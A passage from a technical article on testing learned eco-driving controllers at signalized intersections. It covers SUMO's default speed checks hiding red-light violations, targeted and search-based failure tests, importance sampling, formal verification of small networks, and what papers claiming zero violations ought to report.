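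A reader can easily miss this setting. *How to change the value of default speed mode* (2022), a reply on SUMO's mailing list, explains that users can set the speed mode only through TraCI, the interface for outside programs, so it doesn't appear in the files that describe the vehicles. Another reply, *Red Light Violation* (2021), mentions jmDriveAfterRedTime, which allows violations and does appear in those files. Anyone auditing a study therefore needs both the vehicle files and the control program.

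To confirm the configuration, the tester can command a car to hold 15 m/s through a red light. If the car stops, some check is still on, and a clean record from that set-up is not evidence about the policy. The tester can also find any override by comparing each commanded speed with the speed the car reaches. In SUMO, a speed that the program reads during one step belongs to the previous step, so the tester has to shift one record by one step before comparing them.

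Published results sometimes include an unlabelled test of this kind. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the policy trained with penalties alone ran red lights, so the set-up did allow violations. The simulator alone therefore does not explain why their policy with barriers committed none.

Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, handles the same situation differently: a vehicle can drive through a red signal because it was going too fast to stop. PTV Group's *Driving state of a vehicle* lists "Ignores red signal" as a state that marks such decisions for three seconds. A tester can count these decisions, but needs to check what each simulator permits before comparing the total with one from SUMO.

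### A published example

In *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, Jayawardana and Wu (2022) train a policy in SUMO at a four-way intersection with 30 seconds of green and 4 of yellow. The policy receives the current phase and the time until green. When it controls every car, fuel use falls by 18% and average speed rises by 20% compared with a standard model of human driving.

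Neither the reward nor the listed constraints forbid crossing on red. The reward favours speed and low fuel use and penalizes stopped vehicles. The constraints limit the distance between cars, their speed and their acceleration. Running a red light would usually increase the reward, because the car would keep its speed and avoid stopping, although it might sometimes lower the reward when there is cross traffic. Yet in the published diagrams the cars cross during green, and one stops at the intersection.

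SUMO's default check would explain this. If it was on, the simulator enforced the red lights, and the policy only had to learn to avoid being stopped by it. This explanation is unconfirmed because the paper reports neither the speed mode nor the number of violations. The fuel figures can still stand as results for the policy and the simulator together, and Jayawardana and Wu make no claim about violations. But it would not be safe to assume that the policy would stop a real car at a red light.

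Similar arrangements are common in this field. The citywide study by Jayawardana and colleagues also uses SUMO, and its control problem limits distance, speed and acceleration but has no separate rule for red lights. *Learning the policy for mixed electric platoon control* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rewards only low energy use and short delays. It uses a car-following model to cap the learned acceleration and also caps speed at the limit, so its cars obey the speed limit because of that second cap, not because they learned to.

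Some developers state openly how they divide the work between the policy and separate safety checks. *Learning to Change* (2024) leaves collision avoidance between vehicles to SUMO, which blocks a dangerous command from the policy and brakes instead. In *IntersectionZoo*, a set of SUMO tests for eco-driving policies, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) enforce vehicle safety with rule-based checks and leave it out of the default reward. This is sensible for studying energy use, but any safety result comes from the policy and the checks together. A developer who wants the same result on the road has to put equivalent checks in the car.

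### Tests near the edge

Random traffic produces few difficult approaches, so a tester should create them. The car in the earlier examples needs 63 m to stop from 18 m/s. Useful tests start it 64, 65 and 70 m away when the light turns red, then repeat the series at other speeds. The car cannot stop from 62 m, but a test at that distance can still show whether the software detects this and what it does next.

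The tester can then add disturbances. The light should change both earlier and later than the controller predicts. The car ahead should brake at different rates and moments, including just after the controlled car has committed to crossing. The tester should also combine the two disturbances, because a controller with enough margin for either one alone may not have enough for both.

Kumar and colleagues use 128 simulated scenarios that combine different start times, initial speeds and accelerations. In the examples they show, the car crosses on yellow, stops on yellow and stops for a red light. In the red-light example, it accelerates strongly early in the red phase before braking. The stop is lawful, but a tester should also ask how close the car came to the point where it could no longer stop, because a count of violations doesn't measure that.

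Even if all 128 scenarios produced no violations, the 2.3% bound from the formula would not apply to ordinary driving. The formula requires a random sample of approaches, and these scenarios are deliberately chosen combinations. Targeted tests are good at finding faults but give little information about how often those faults occur.

A safety filter needs a harsher test than the policy does because its guarantee is supposed to hold whatever action the policy proposes. The tester can replace the policy with one that always proposes full acceleration. Another replacement could alternate between speeding up for the current green and braking for the next one, which might expose the weakness in Yang and colleagues' rule for choosing between greens. If the filter keeps the vehicle safe only with a well-trained policy, part of the safety comes from the policy.

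The test intersections should also differ from those used in training. *IntersectionZoo* contains 16,334 intersections from ten US cities. Policies that Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues trained in Salt Lake City performed poorly in Atlanta. On artificial intersections with combinations of features left out of training, human-like driving did better than the trained policies in almost all cases. These tests measured emissions and traffic flow, not violations, but they give good reason to doubt that a controller with no violations at a few familiar lights would also have none in a new city.

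### Searching for failures

A computer can choose the next test from the results of earlier ones. The tester first defines a margin, such as how far short of the line the car stops, and the conditions the computer may change, such as the starting speed, the timing error and when the car ahead brakes. A run that ends 3 m from the line is a better starting point for the next test than one that ends 15 m away. The computer changes the conditions slightly, keeps the changes that reduce the margin, and repeats this until it finds a violation or runs out of attempts.

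The search needs limits, because any controller will fail if a light can turn red without warning when the car is 10 m away. The tester should restrict the search to plausible conditions and to states in which the car can still act lawfully. The search should also start from several points, since making small changes from only one can leave it stuck at a local optimum and miss a worse case elsewhere.

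When a search finds a violation, the developer can repeat the case and correct it. If the search finds none, the result gives no upper bound on the violation rate, because the runs are not a random sample. How strongly it supports the claim of zero violations depends on whether the same search finds faults that the tester has deliberately put into the controller.

### Estimating rare violations

A tester can estimate the violation rate by making rare events more common in simulation and then correcting for their increased frequency, a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose the green light ends unexpectedly early in 1 cycle out of 10,000, and the controller runs the light in 5% of those cases. This causes 5 violations per million approaches, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain none.

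The tester instead makes the green end early in half of the 10,000 simulations. About 250 of those 5,000 runs then end in a violation. Early endings are 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each violation counts as only 1/5,000. The estimate is

250 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 5 per million,

with a standard error of about 6%. Direct simulation would need some 50 million runs for the same precision.

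But this estimate covers only violations caused by early endings. The other 5,000 runs had normal signals, and even if none of them had a violation, the rate under normal conditions could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. That is 120 times the estimated rate from early endings, so reporting only the 5 per million would greatly overstate what the test had shown. The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of early endings, and would be ten times as high if they occurred in 1 cycle out of 1,000.

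*Splitting* estimates the rate of rare violations in stages. Suppose 1 run in 100 brings the car within 10 m of the edge of the recoverable set, 1 in 100 of those comes within 3 m, and 1 in 100 of those ends in a violation. The overall rate is one in a million, but the tester can estimate each stage's probability with thousands of runs by restarting from states that reached the previous stage. This works only if the margin shrinks before the violation. It does not help if a camera suddenly reads red as green while the car is far from the edge.

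### Proving properties of a small network

Formal verification covers every input in a region rather than a sample of them. For a car near a red light, a verifier might try to prove that the network always brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more when the speed is between 14 and 15 m/s.

Suppose a very small network calculates

h₁ = max(0, v − 10),  h₂ = max(0, v − 12),  a = h₂ − h₁.

For every speed in this range the output is −2 m/s², so the property holds. A simple verifier calculates the range of each part separately, getting 4 to 5 for h₁ and 2 to 3 for h₂, so it can only place a between −3 and −1. That range is too wide to prove the property, because the calculation doesn't account for both parts depending on the same speed. If the verifier splits the speeds at 14.5 m/s and repeats the calculation, each half gives a range for a from −2.5 to −1.5, and the proof succeeds.

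With more inputs, splitting takes much more computation. Cutting each of eight inputs into ten parts creates 100 million boxes. An exact verifier can instead consider which of the max functions are active, but 120 of them have up to 2¹²⁰ combinations, so the program has to rule out most combinations without checking them one by one.

The best-known example from control is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, one version of which uses 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. In 2017, a program called Reluplex proved several safety properties of these networks and found inputs that violated others, though some checks ran out of time. Newer programs can check much larger networks, but mostly for small regions around a given input. There is no single size limit, because the difficulty also depends on the number of inputs, the region and the property being checked.

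Policies for red lights are often smaller than that. Yang and colleagues' network has 120 hidden units in layers of 64, 32, 16 and 8, and Jayawardana and Wu's has two layers of 64. Both use curved functions instead of the max function, so a verifier has to bound each curve above and below. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' policy is a single matrix with no hidden layers, which makes it much easier to analyse. None of these policies takes camera images, whose many thousands of inputs would make a comparable proof far harder.

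A proof about one output does not show that the car stops, because a stop from 18 m/s takes about 65 updates, and loose bounds grow looser with each update the verifier carries them through. It is easier to prove that no single action takes the car out of a chosen safe set. If the motion model is correct, that proof is enough for the whole approach to the light.

A clipping filter sets the final command to the smaller of the network's proposal and a safe upper limit, so the command can never exceed that limit, whatever the network does. The developer then has to verify only the limit's formula and the code that applies it. This is usually a better use of effort than verifying the network, unless the network will drive without a filter.

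### What to report

A paper that claims zero violations should give enough detail for others to judge the test. The most useful measures are:

- violations per approach on which one was possible, with the number of approaches and the upper bound;
- the speed of each violating car and how long the light had been red;
- how often the filter changed an action, and by how much;
- how often the filter found no solution, and what the car did then;
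- results for the same policy and the same scenarios without the filter.

A violation rate can't be calculated from incidents alone, as in the Tesla investigation, so the number of approaches to traffic lights is also needed. Recording the vehicle's speed and how long the light had been red distinguishes violations that would otherwise count the same.

Controllers with zero violations can differ in how close they came to one. In Yang and colleagues' regular runs with 20% of vehicles connected, the closest that any car came to a red light averaged 7.1 m for the learned policy with barriers and 3.6 m for the hand-written controller. In the disturbed runs, these distances fell to 6.5 m and 2.9 m. Both controllers had zero violations, but the hand-written one had less room for an error in position. The smallest distance in any run would be more informative, since an average can hide a near miss.

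Yang and colleagues do not report how often their filter intervened or how often it had no solution. The second figure matters more for their guarantee, because a run can end without a violation by luck when the filter had no solution at several steps. Even without violations, frequent interventions would show that the policy relies heavily on the filter, so an error in the filter's signal data or braking limit would matter more.

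Removing the filter shows how much it contributes. If the policy runs 50 red lights in 10,000 approaches without the filter and none with it, the filter has prevented violations. If it runs none in either case, the policy may have learned the rule well, or the scenarios may have been too easy. Running a deliberately bad controller, such as one that never brakes, through the same scenarios shows whether they were too easy. If that controller also commits no violations, the test cannot support any claim about red lights.
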